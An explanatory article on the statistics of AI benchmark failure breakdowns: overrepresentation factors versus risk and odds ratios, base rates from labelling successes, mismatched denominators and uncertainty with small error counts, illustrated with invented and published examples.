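# How to read failure breakdowns from small error samples: overrepresentation, base rates and uncertainty

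## What is a failure breakdown, and why do so many rest on a few dozen errors?

A failure breakdown is a table or chart that divides the questions an AI model got wrong into categories, such as school subjects or kinds of mistake. Developers and outside testers publish one alongside a model's test score. The score shows how often the model went wrong, and the breakdown shows where or how. If geometry makes up a fifth of the test but two fifths of the errors, for example, readers typically conclude that the model is weak at geometry. Such conclusions are often based on only a few dozen wrong answers, or fewer than ten for the strongest models on some well-known tests.

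A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An *attempt* is one run of a model on one question. A *failure* is a question or task that the model gets wrong under the scoring rule, and the *error rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of questions. The error rate therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, gives no points on one four-choice science test to an answer in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on that test, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Some of its failures presumably came from getting the science wrong and others from using the wrong format, and the error rate doesn't separate the two.

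### From failures to a breakdown

Making a failure breakdown means collecting the failures, giving each one a category, counting the failures in each category, and comparing the counts with the make-up of the benchmark. In an invented example, a model takes a test of 200 mathematics questions, 40 of them on geometry, and attempts each question once. It gets 24 wrong, 10 of them on geometry.

| Invented example | Failed | Correct | All questions | Error rate |
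|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Other subjects | 14 | 146 | 160 | 8.75% |
| Whole test | 24 | 176 | 200 | 12% |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two table, after its four central counts (10, 30, 14 and 146). Geometry has a *benchmark share* of 20%, because 40 of the 200 questions are geometry, and an *error share* of 42%, because 10 of the 24 failures are. Error share divided by benchmark share gives the *overrepresentation factor*, here 2.08. A pie chart of the failures would show only the 10 and the 14, which aren't enough to tell whether geometry is overrepresented.

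Geometry is a *question category*, so a question belongs to it whether or not the model answers correctly. Many breakdowns instead sort failures by *failure mode*, which describes how the attempt went wrong. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) prefer failure modes in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, because knowing that a model failed a question on differential equations doesn't show whether it misunderstood the question, miscalculated or applied a wrong axiom. In their method, a second language model compares each failed attempt with a reference answer and other models' correct answers, where available, and writes a short label for the first major error. The second model then merges the labels into broader categories and assigns every failure to one of them. Across 35 datasets, this method produced 17 categories. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by missing required elements.

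Other teams rely more on people. For *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a bilingual test that combines text and images, four team members wrote free-form comments on 150 wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model grouped the comments, and the team settled on five categories. The published chart shows how common each category is among 62 responses. For *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests laboratory decisions, three models answered 100 questions on organic synthesis, and two experts read every answer that fell short of full marks. This produced 257 error labels, or about 86 per model.

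### Why the failures are few

The number of failures is the number of questions times the error rate, and one of those two numbers is often small.

GPQA Diamond is a good place to see the error rate shrink. It consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and it is the test on which Yi-34B-Chat did so badly. Its makers kept only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right. On 1 September 2026 the leaderboard on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 95.45%, which is 189 right and nine wrong. (Strictly, nine wrong per pass. Vals AI describes two ways of posing the questions, with and without worked examples, and the runner-up's 95.20% matches no whole number out of 198, so the percentages look like averages over both.)

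Newer models fail even fewer questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5% on 19 November 2026. Each score means about seven failures. When seven failures are split among three sciences, one question changes a science's share of the errors by 14 percentage points. Chemistry would account for 43% of the errors with three failures and 57% with four.

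Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated", along with many other classic tests in science, mathematics and coding. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores are too close together to tell apart reliably. Top models often have few failures on such benchmarks, but not always, since scores can also bunch at a low level.

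Harder tasks push the error rate back up, but they cost more to write and run, and many of the newer tests are short. Among those Artificial Analysis lists, Terminal-Bench 4.1 (work at a computer's command line) has 66 tasks, CritPt v2 (research-level physics) has 70 and FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) has 132. A model that failed half of Terminal-Bench 4.1 would produce 33 failures. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, one full run of the 30 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 71 hours on average and cost $1,575. The model solved 40% of the tasks, so a run left about 18 failures.

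The MMLU-Pro benchmark has 12,000 questions, so a model that answered 90% of them correctly would leave 1,200 failures. A computer can count these by subject, because every question is labeled with its subject. But to sort them by failure mode, somebody has to read the attempts. The experts who checked problems and solutions for *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) needed about 24 minutes for each. At that pace, 1,200 failures would take about 480 hours.

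AI agents work through a task in many steps, so their failures take longer to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had three experts find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined total of about 27 minutes per failure, and still marked between 15% and 30% of their verdicts as uncertain.

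So researchers read a sample, or have a model draft the labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting by reading roughly a hundred runs from end to end. It calls this "intentionally laborious" because the reading is how a team discovers which categories it needs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had 1,794 agent runs with more than 63,000 steps and judged purely manual labelling prohibitively expensive, so a language model drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each run and settled them. Computing costs limited even the fully automatic method of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who sampled about a tenth of the failures. Their sample of some 7,000 failures came from 83 models, an average of 84 per model to spread over 17 categories.

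### Chance, intervals and p-values

Small counts are a problem because of *sampling variation*, the differences between results that come from luck in which questions ended up on the test and how the model happened to answer them. The invented model might get seven of another 40 geometry questions by the same writers wrong, or thirteen. Rerunning the same questions also changes results. For models that score around 90% on GPQA Diamond, OpenRouter reports standard deviations (a common measure of spread) from zero to 1.9 percentage points. The upper figure is nearly four questions, for a model that fails about 19. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that with one run per task, two categories of similar size in a breakdown may swap places on a rerun.

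A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that allows for this luck. If the study were repeated many times and the interval recalculated each time, a stated proportion of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. The 40% score on the 30 Android tasks has an interval of 24% to 56%, so 30 tasks can hardly distinguish a model that solves a quarter of such tasks from one that solves more than half. That interval is for the whole test, and the interval for a category with six of the tasks would be far wider.

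A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given assumption were true, usually that there is no real effect. For the invented test, the assumption is that the model is no more likely to fail a geometry question than any other. The p-value is then the probability that chance alone would put 10 or more of the 24 failures in geometry. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the pattern is a fluke, but the calculation already assumes that only chance is at work.

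A high p-value is just as easy to misread. Epoch AI used p-values to check whether AI companies' own GPQA scores differed from its independent measurements. The p-values were well above 0.05 for all the top models tested, so Epoch AI found no sign of inflated scores. That doesn't prove the scores were accurate. Epoch AI's measurements had a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of around 2 to 3 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest exaggeration.

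### What people do with breakdowns

A developer who sees geometry at twice its expected share of the errors may collect more geometry problems for the next round of training. A breakdown can also give developers a reason not to target one kind of error. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts the repairs in a claim. Researchers tested it on 1,500 cases and read the 81 that scored poorly. The genuine errors among them were of several kinds, with none dominant, and the researchers concluded that improving general robustness was more promising than targeting one kind of mistake.

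Other readers want to know where they can trust a model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues list choosing between models as one use of their method, and a hospital or a law firm might also avoid using a model for the kinds of work where it fails most. For these decisions, categories with few failures need as much scrutiny as those with many, because they may contain too few questions for failures to show up. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sorts 500 questions about everyday situations into ten types of constraint. At least one model failed a question in each of nine types, but the tenth, where no model failed, contains only two questions.

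Breakdowns are also used to explain a model's limits to its users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) prompts a language model to turn lists of errors into general descriptions of the questions another model will probably get wrong, so that users can learn them.

These uses depend on different claims being true, so it helps to ask separately whether the pattern is real in these data, whether it would recur, and what causes it.

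Whether the pattern is real in these data depends on counting and labelling. In the invented example, geometry accounts for 42% of the failures and 20% of the questions, so it is overrepresented, provided that the ten geometry answers really were wrong. Such labels can be mistaken. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, a substantial fraction of the 81 low-scoring answers were not errors and differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail.

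Recurrence concerns questions that the model hasn't been asked yet. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, formally distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the wider population are larger because they have to allow for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models, or two categories within one model's results, can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence for a difference beyond it is weak.

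The cause of a pattern is even harder to establish. NIST fitted a statistical model to the answers of 22 language models on GPQA Diamond and found that the chemistry questions were harder for them than the physics or biology questions. That finding rests on far more failures than any leading model's seven, but it doesn't show whether the models know less chemistry or the chemists wrote trickier questions. A developer deciding whether to add chemistry to the training data would want to know which.

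## What does an overrepresentation factor measure?

The overrepresentation factor is a category's share of the errors divided by its share of the benchmark. This equals the category's error rate divided by the overall error rate, so the factor compares how often the model fails, although people usually describe it as comparing what the failures and the benchmark consist of. Readers often mistake it for a risk ratio, an odds ratio or a rate difference, which can all be calculated from the same counts.

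### From shares to error rates

The equality follows from Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. Write P(failure | geometry) for the probability that the model fails a question, given that the question is on geometry, and P(geometry | failure) for the probability that a question is on geometry, given that the model failed it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(geometry | failure) = P(failure | geometry) × P(geometry) / P(failure)

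Dividing both sides by P(geometry) gives:

P(geometry | failure) / P(geometry) = P(failure | geometry) / P(failure)

The left side is geometry's share of the errors divided by its share of the benchmark, and the right side is geometry's error rate divided by the overall error rate. In the invented example, the left side is 41.7% / 20% and the right side is 25% / 12%. Both round to 2.08, and they are exactly equal because both sides, written in counts, are (10 × 200) / (24 × 40).

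Dividing the actual number of failures by the *expected count* gives the same factor. The expected count is the number of failures geometry would have if it failed at the overall error rate, here 12% of 40, or 4.8. Geometry has 10 failures, and 10 / 4.8 is again 2.08.

Readers can therefore calculate the factor from accuracy figures alone, without a breakdown of the failures. If a developer reports 75% accuracy on geometry and 88% overall, the factor for geometry is (100 − 75) / (100 − 88) = 2.08. Multiplying a published factor by the overall error rate gives the category's error rate.

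The percentages involved are easy to mix up. The ten geometry failures are 42% of the failures, 25% of the geometry questions and 5% of all the questions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) sorts language models' unfaithful outputs into types of mistake, but gives each type as a percentage of all outputs, including faithful ones. An appendix explains this. A reader who missed it and took the figures as shares of the errors would greatly underestimate those shares.

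Specialists make this mistake too. Sosa (2022), in *Using Disproportionate Impact Methods to Identify Equity Gaps*, applies the same ratio of shares to college students, with passing a course in place of failing a question, and calls it the proportionality index. At Fullerton College in California, African American students were 3.7% of the students in graded courses and 3.0% of those who passed, for an index of 0.82. Sosa interprets this to mean that they are "successful in courses only 3.0% of the time", but 3.0% is their share of the students who passed, and Sosa's own table gives their success rate as 54.5%.

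### Twice as often as what?

A factor of 2.08 means that the model fails geometry questions about twice as often as it fails questions on the whole test. The whole test includes the 40 geometry questions, whose failures raise the average in the denominator. The model fails only 8.75% of the other questions, so it fails geometry questions 2.86 times as often. This ratio is called the *risk ratio*, the error rate inside a category divided by the error rate outside it. Many people who hear that geometry is "two times overrepresented" will mistake the overrepresentation factor for the risk ratio.

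| Measure | Calculation | Invented example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrepresentation factor | 25% / 12% | 2.08 | How many times as often does the model fail geometry as the test overall? |
| Risk ratio | 25% / 8.75% | 2.86 | How many times as often does it fail geometry as the other subjects? |
| Odds ratio | (10 / 30) / (14 / 146) | 3.48 | How many times as high are the odds of failure in geometry? |
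| Rate difference | 25% − 8.75% | 16 points | How many more failures per 100 questions are there in geometry? |

The *odds* of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of correct answers. When failures are rare, the odds are close to the error rate, and the *odds ratio* is close to the risk ratio. When failures are common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so reading an odds ratio of 3.48 as "three and a half times as likely to fail" would exaggerate the problem. Researchers report odds ratios mostly because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them.

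Odds ratios do have an advantage, because switching from failures to correct answers simply inverts them. The overrepresentation factor doesn't invert this way. Geometry supplies 30 of the 176 correct answers, or 17%, which is 0.85 times its benchmark share. A developer could therefore use the same results to report that geometry is 108% overrepresented among the failures or, much more mildly, that it is 15% underrepresented among the correct answers.

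The *rate difference* is the most useful of the four for estimating how many failures an improvement would remove. If the model failed geometry at the same rate as the other subjects, it would get 3.5 geometry questions wrong on average instead of 10, removing 6.5 of the 24 failures.

Comparing a category with an average that includes it shrinks the measured gap, and the effect is greatest when the category is large. In its *Methodology Note 2022 Update* (2022), the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office changed the state's official measure of gaps between student groups for this reason. Colleges used to compare each group with all students, and now compare it with all *other* students. In the note's worked example, white students make up 62% of the total, and 53.3% of them persist in their studies, against 51.9% of all students and 49.6% of all other students. The new comparison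 widens the gap from 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points, which puts it outside the note's 2.2-point margin of error.

In 2019, OJJDP, the US government's office for juvenile justice, began requiring states to report shares instead of relative rates. Its review of research on racial disparities cites figures that put Black youths at 15% of all young people in the country and 41% of those whom courts have committed to residential placement. Dividing 41 by 15 gives an overrepresentation factor of 2.7. The same two shares give a risk ratio of 3.9 against all other youths. A 2019 census of young people in custody gives a risk ratio of 4.4 against white youths alone. The census covers a slightly different population, but most of the difference between the three numbers comes from the choice of comparison group.

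The risk ratio also has a weakness, because "all others" combines different groups. *Methods for Assessing Racial/Ethnic Disproportionality in Special Education*, a guide for US school districts, cautions that risk ratios may not be comparable between districts whose populations differ substantially. The same problem affects benchmarks. If the invented test had 100 more easy arithmetic questions and the model got them all right, geometry's risk ratio would rise from 2.86 to 4.64 and its factor from 2.08 to 3.13, even though the model would be no worse at geometry.

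### Converting between the two, and the ceiling

Converting a risk ratio into a factor takes only the category's benchmark share, *p*. The overall error rate is an average of the rates inside and outside the category, weighted by size:

overall error rate = p × inside rate + (1 − p) × outside rate

The factor is the inside rate divided by this average. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the outside rate turns the inside rate into the risk ratio (RR):

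factor = RR / (p × RR + 1 − p)

For geometry this is 2.86 / (0.2 × 2.86 + 0.8), or 2.08. A reader who has the factor and wants the risk ratio can rearrange the formula:

RR = factor × (1 − p) / (1 − p × factor)

When a category is a tiny part of the benchmark, *p* is near zero and the two measures nearly agree. They separate as the category grows. Suppose the model's error rates stayed at 25% for geometry and 8.75% for everything else, but the test contained more or less geometry. The risk ratio would be 2.86 in every row of this table:

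| Geometry's benchmark share | Overall error rate | Factor | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6% | 2.61 | 10.5 |
| 20% (the invented example) | 12% | 2.08 | 5 |
| 40% | 15.3% | 1.64 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 18.5% | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 21.8% | 1.15 | 1.25 |

The last column is there because the factor has a maximum. A category can't contain more than 100% of the failures, so its factor can't exceed 1/*p*. For a category with 60% of the questions, the maximum is 1.67, which it reaches only if it contains every failure.

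A category's error rate can't exceed 100%, so the factor also can't exceed 1 divided by the overall error rate. Whichever limit is lower applies. This limit is low on hard benchmarks, where the overall error rate is high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 40% of Android Developers' programming tasks and failed 60%, so no category, however small, could have a factor above 1.67 for that model. A rule such as "investigate anything above 2" would never flag a category there.

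Factors are therefore not directly comparable between categories of different sizes. Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, discuss the same problem in data mining, where the ratio is called lift. In their example, two patterns both have a lift of 1.95, but the highest possible lift is 2 for the first and 10 for the second. They rescale each lift to its position between the lowest and highest values it could have taken, which gives 0.975 and 0.195.

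Dividing the factor by its maximum doesn't help much with a failure breakdown, because the result is the error share. Geometry's factor could have been anything from 0 to 5, and 2.08 / 5 is about 0.417, which is geometry's share of the errors. The risk ratio is better for comparing categories of different sizes, since the benchmark share doesn't limit how high it can go. However, if every failure falls inside one category, the failure rate outside it is zero and the risk ratio is infinite.

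### High factors, low error rates and large counts

Because the factor is relative to the overall error rate, a good model can have high factors. Suppose one model fails 1% of a test and 4% of the chemistry questions in it, while another fails 40% of the test and 60% of the chemistry questions. The first has a chemistry factor of 4 and the second a factor of 1.5. The first is still the better choice for chemistry questions because it gets 96% of them right, compared with 40% for the second.

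OJJDP's review gives a real example of this, using ratios of one group's rate to another's. Massachusetts held 133 of every 100,000 Black youths in residential placement and 19 of every 100,000 white youths, a ratio of 7.0. In Indiana the rates were 298 and 138, a ratio of 2.2. Massachusetts was more unequal, but a Black youth in Indiana was more than twice as likely to be in placement as one in Massachusetts. The ratio doesn't show how high either rate is, so a breakdown should give a category's error rate next to its factor.

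The category with the most failures may also have an unremarkable factor. In the invented example, the other subjects account for 14 of the 24 failures, more than geometry does, but have a factor of 0.73. Sosa's figures from Fullerton College show the same pattern. Of 69,400 students, 23,390 did not pass, and 12,751 of these were Hispanic. This was by far the largest count of any group, but the factor was 1.08 because half of all the students were Hispanic. Pacific Islander students had the highest factor, 1.38, although only 133 of them did not pass.

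Which group should get attention first depends on the aim. Sosa calculates that closing the gap with all other students would take 1,893 more passes among Hispanic students and 37 among Pacific Islander students. Each figure is the rate difference multiplied by the size of the group, as are the 6.5 avoidable geometry failures above. A developer who wants to raise a model's total score should rank categories by this product, but the overrepresentation factor is more useful for finding unusual weaknesses.

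### The same ratio in other fields

Several fields use this ratio under different names. Geneticists call it *fold enrichment*. For example, a researcher with a list of genes active in a tumour divides the share of listed genes that have some function by the share of all genes that have it.

In data mining, *lift* compares how often shoppers buy two products together with how often they would if the purchases were independent. Hahsler and Hornik (2008) show in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* that lift equals the observed count divided by the expected count, the same calculation as geometry's 10 / 4.8. They also simulated a month of supermarket transactions in which purchases of different products were independent, and still found 50 rules linking two products with a lift above 2.

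Drug safety has separate names for the factor and the risk ratio. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and look for effects that come up unusually often with one drug. For a given drug and side effect, the reports fall into a two-by-two table:

| | This side effect | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | A | B |
| All other drugs | C | D |

The *relative reporting ratio*, or observed-to-expected ratio, divides A by its expected count, (A + B) × (A + C) / (A + B + C + D). The *proportional reporting ratio* is

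[A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

The comparison group in this second formula, C and D, excludes the drug of interest. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* defines both ratios. If we replace the drug with geometry and the side effect with failure, the four counts are 10, 30, 14 and 146. The relative reporting ratio is then 2.08, the same as the overrepresentation factor, and the proportional reporting ratio is 2.86, the same as the risk ratio. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, which applies these methods to one drug, calls the proportional reporting ratio analogous to relative risk, another name for the risk ratio.

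Descriptions of the comparison group aren't always this precise. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the proportional reporting ratio on British reports, and their abstract describes a comparison with "all drugs in the database". Read literally, that would include the drug itself and give the relative reporting ratio. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that the expected value comes from reports that don't contain the product. In a database of thousands of drugs, the difference hardly matters, because each drug has a tiny share of the reports and the conversion formula gives nearly the same number either way. It matters more in a benchmark with five subjects, where each subject usually has a much larger share.

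A benchmark records correct answers as well as failures, so it can give the actual error rate for every question category. A drug-safety database doesn't record the patients who took a drug without trouble. The proportional reporting ratio uses reports of other side effects instead, so it compares the make-up of reports and can't give a patient's actual risk.

Evans and colleagues flagged a drug and side effect for investigation only if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three reported cases, and the combination reached a minimum score on a statistical test of whether chance could explain the pattern. Among 15 newly marketed drugs, 481 combinations met all three conditions. On closer evaluation, 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

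## What does a category have to be compared with?

Geometry has a benchmark share because every question on the test has a subject, including those the model got right, but a failure mode has no such share. Suppose a developer reports that 79% of a model's failures are reasoning errors. That figure comes from reading only the failures, so there is no benchmark share to divide it by. Reasoning errors may well be the model's most common problem, and worth fixing for that reason, but the developer can't call them overrepresented.

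A question category differs from a failure mode because a person could assign it before the model answers. They can see in advance that a question is on geometry or contains an image, but not that the answer will contain a reasoning error.

### What a question tests and why a model fails it

A model can fail a question for a reason that has little to do with what the question tests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore prefer to group errors by failure mode. One of their examples asks for every set of positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose cubes add up to 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older Google model, found that 10, 10 and 1 work. It wrote out all three orders in its working but gave only one as its final answer. A breakdown by subject would count this as a failure in mathematics, although the model had found the numbers.

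To find the cause, the second language model in their method lists what a correct solution needs and checks the failed answer against each item, quoting the evidence. For the cubes question, it listed six requirements, of which the failed answer met three, partly met two and missed one. The second model labelled the error "Incomplete solution set".

The researchers applied this to MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning. About 44% of the sampled errors were things like miscalculations, miscounts and incomplete answers, which have little to do with reasoning. That percentage depends on what counts as reasoning. Miscalculations alone were 22% of the errors, so counting them as reasoning errors would halve it. Even so, a high failure rate on reasoning questions is weak evidence that faulty reasoning caused the failures.

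The method can't show overrepresentation because it produces error shares without base rates. It uses correct answers only for comparison and never labels them, and its instructions are to identify the error that made the answer wrong.

### Labelling the successes

The missing base rate comes from labelling successes in the same way as failures. Take another invented case, separate from the geometry test. A model answers 200 questions and gets 50 wrong. A reader finds hedging, such as "I think" or "might", in 30 of the 50 failures, or 60%. What that means depends on the 150 successes:

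| Successes with hedging (invented) | All answers with hedging | Factor | Error rate when hedging | Error rate when not hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (10%) | 45 (22.5%) | 2.67 | 67% | 13% |
| 90 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 135 (90%) | 165 (82.5%) | 0.73 | 18% | 57% |

In the middle row, hedging appears in 60% of the failures and 60% of the successes, so a hedged answer is just as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one. In the bottom row, hedging is a sign that the answer is probably right. A pie chart of the failures would look the same in all three cases.

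A random sample of the successes is enough, but the two groups then have to be weighted by their shares of all answers. Suppose the reader labels all 50 failures but only 50 of the 150 successes, and finds hedging in 30 of the failures (60%) and five of the successes (10%). Pooling the two groups gives hedging in 35 of 100 answers and a factor of 1.71, which is too low because failures make up half of the pool but only a quarter of all answers. The correct base rate is 25% × 60% + 75% × 10% = 22.5%, which gives a factor of 2.67 again. The odds ratio doesn't require weighting, and is 13.5 whether the reader labels 50 successes or all 150.

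Some labels, such as "wrong final answer", can't apply to a success. Any label that appears only in failures has a factor of 1 divided by the overall error rate, however common or rare the label is, so the factor contains no information about the label. In the invented geometry test, which has a 12% error rate, every such label would have a factor of 8.33.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, show a way around this. They studied BiDAF, an early model that answered questions by picking out words from a passage. Four of the ten experts in their user study suspected that it was easily distracted, for example by a second person's name when the answer was a person. It had made 192 errors of this kind, 5.7% of all its errors. Since "distracted" describes only wrong answers, the researchers looked instead at something they could check before the model answered: whether the passage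 contained a rival name, date or number of the right type. BiDAF got 79% of questions with such a rival exactly right, compared with 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, date or number. Rivals hardly affected its overall accuracy, although they may have caused some individual errors.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, has the same gap, as its makers point out. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, and gave each model six attempts per question. For each question a model got wrong at least once, another language model, Claude Fable 5.2, read one of that model's wrong answers, assigned it a main cause and noted behaviours such as hedging.

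Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the combinations they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Anthropic's models may express doubt when they are likely to be wrong, which would be useful to a user, or they may hedge just as much when they are right. Kelly and colleagues labelled no correct responses, so they "cannot say whether hedging is more common when a model is wrong".

Their main finding about causes is that errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Of the questions, 58% include an image. The ratio of the two, 1.26, isn't an overrepresentation factor, because the 73% refers to a failure mode and the 58% to a question category. A model can also fail a question with an image by perceiving the image correctly but reasoning badly about it.

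The accuracy figures do give a proper overrepresentation factor. On the 136 original questions, which the researchers changed slightly to make the other 408, the models averaged 83% in the vision category and about 90.5% overall. The error rates are therefore 17% and about 9.5%, so the rate for vision questions is about 1.8 times the overall rate.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) supply the missing comparison for hedging, using five other models, all with downloadable weights. They asked the models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without a key detail, and labelled hedging in both right and wrong answers. The models did hedge more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers compared with 11.1% of right ones.

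A category can make up most of the errors and still be underrepresented among them, as confident wording slightly was in the same data. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, but so did 89% of the right answers. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with about 44% for all attempted answers, a ratio of 0.91.

AI agents make mistakes in successful runs too. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) found at least one local error that did not decide the outcome by itself in 75.2% of failed runs and 54.3% of successful ones. Because failed runs were 86% of the total, the share of failed runs with such an error was only 1.04 times the share of all runs with one.

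*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) labels failure modes in both successful and failed runs of agents that diagnose computer outages. Repeating steps was the most common mode, but for Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 59% of one group and 71% of the other. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a faulty result, was rarer overall but appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. Part of that gap may come from the definition, since a successful run has fewer faulty results to approve.

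### Mismatched denominators

Dividing a category's share of the failures by its share of the benchmark can give the wrong factor if the agent attempted a different mix of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them on web browsing, and a tester runs all 20 browsing tasks but only 30 of the other 80. The agent fails 20% of each kind, which is four browsing tasks and six others. Browsing makes up 40% of the failures and 20% of the benchmark, which gives a factor of 2. But it also makes up 40% of the attempted tasks, so the correct factor is 1.

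The figures from Sadi and colleagues show the same problem in real data. Half of their prompts lacked a key detail, and the models often responded to these by asking for clarification. This table gives the factor for the incomplete prompts under three ways of counting:

| Failures counted | Compared with | Error share | Comparison share | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | All prompts | 47% | 50% | 0.95 |
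| Wrong answers | Attempted answers | 47% | 40% | 1.17 |
| Wrong answers and non-answers | All prompts | 63% | 50% | 1.26 |

The first row is a mismatch, which makes missing details look slightly helpful. The other two rows are both consistent. The second measures how often an attempted answer is wrong, and the third measures how often a prompt fails to get a correct answer. The raters originally marked many clarification requests as wrong answers, and the researchers reclassified 247 replies after an audit.

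Questions and attempts are also easy to confuse. *Humanity's First Exam* records wrong answers in 5,552 attempts, which cover 1,492 combinations of question and model and 385 questions. Kelly and colleagues report causes as shares of attempts but hedging as a share of combinations. Models got one spatial reasoning question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, so it counts 78 times in a tally of attempts and once in a tally of questions. Either unit can work if the base rate uses it too. A category's share of the attempts equals its share of the questions only if every question gets the same number of attempts, which isn't the case when testers rerun failed tasks.

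Labels can be a third unit. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, allows several failure modes per failed run and reports each mode's share of all labels. If failed runs had two labels on average, a mode with 40% of the labels would appear in 80% of those runs.

Sometimes the breakdown covers only selected failures. If researchers read only the lowest-scoring answers, they will see too many from categories where partial credit is rare. For example, if wrong geometry proofs got zero and flawed essays got half marks, geometry would dominate the sample even if the model failed at both equally often. A random sample of the failures avoids this. Missing records can also distort the selection. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) counts agent runs without a usable record as failures in its headline scores but leaves them out of its failure breakdown. If crashes destroyed records mostly in one category,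 that category's share of the errors would be too low.

Refusals and timeouts can also count as failures without showing that the model got anything wrong. They are rare in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 95% of the failed attempts are wrong answers. But refusals make up 18% of Claude Opus 5.5's failures, and they are concentrated in a few groups of similar questions. A category containing those groups could look like a weakness in skill even though a safety filter caused the failures. In *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, up to 43% of a small model's failures come from running out of permitted steps.

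These cases can be hard to spot afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 runs by a team of agents in which the model provider's content filter blocked a request. The experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attribute four of these failures to the coordinating agent and 21 to other agents, mostly the web browsing agent. Counting failures by agent would make the browsing agent look worse than it was.

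### Who chose the benchmark share?

A category's share of a benchmark reflects what the benchmark's creators chose to include, and may be far from its share of the questions people ask in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It later removed questions that were ambiguous or that people found hard. This filtering eliminated three of the 23 planned categories. Of the 136 groups of questions that remained, 17 are on spatial reasoning and two are on logical deduction. Kelly and colleagues caution that the result isn't "a uniform sample of everyday queries".

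The invented mathematics test has the same limitation. Geometry makes up 20% of it only because the test's writer chose to include 40 geometry questions. If 5% of a user's questions were about geometry, the same error rates would make geometry 13% of the failures instead of 42%. To predict the failures they will see, users need the error rate for each category and the mix of questions they ask.

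## How uncertain is the factor with a few dozen failures?

The invented model's overrepresentation factor of 2.08 for geometry is based on 24 failures and is compatible with a true factor from about 1.2 to 3.1. Geometry is probably a weakness, but it could be slight or severe. This range applies to the factor on other questions of the same kind, and other purposes need a different calculation or none at all.

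### Uncertain about what?

The model's results on these 200 questions in this run are known exactly, apart from possible mistakes in scoring or labelling. A developer who only wants to know where this run went wrong doesn't need the confidence interval.

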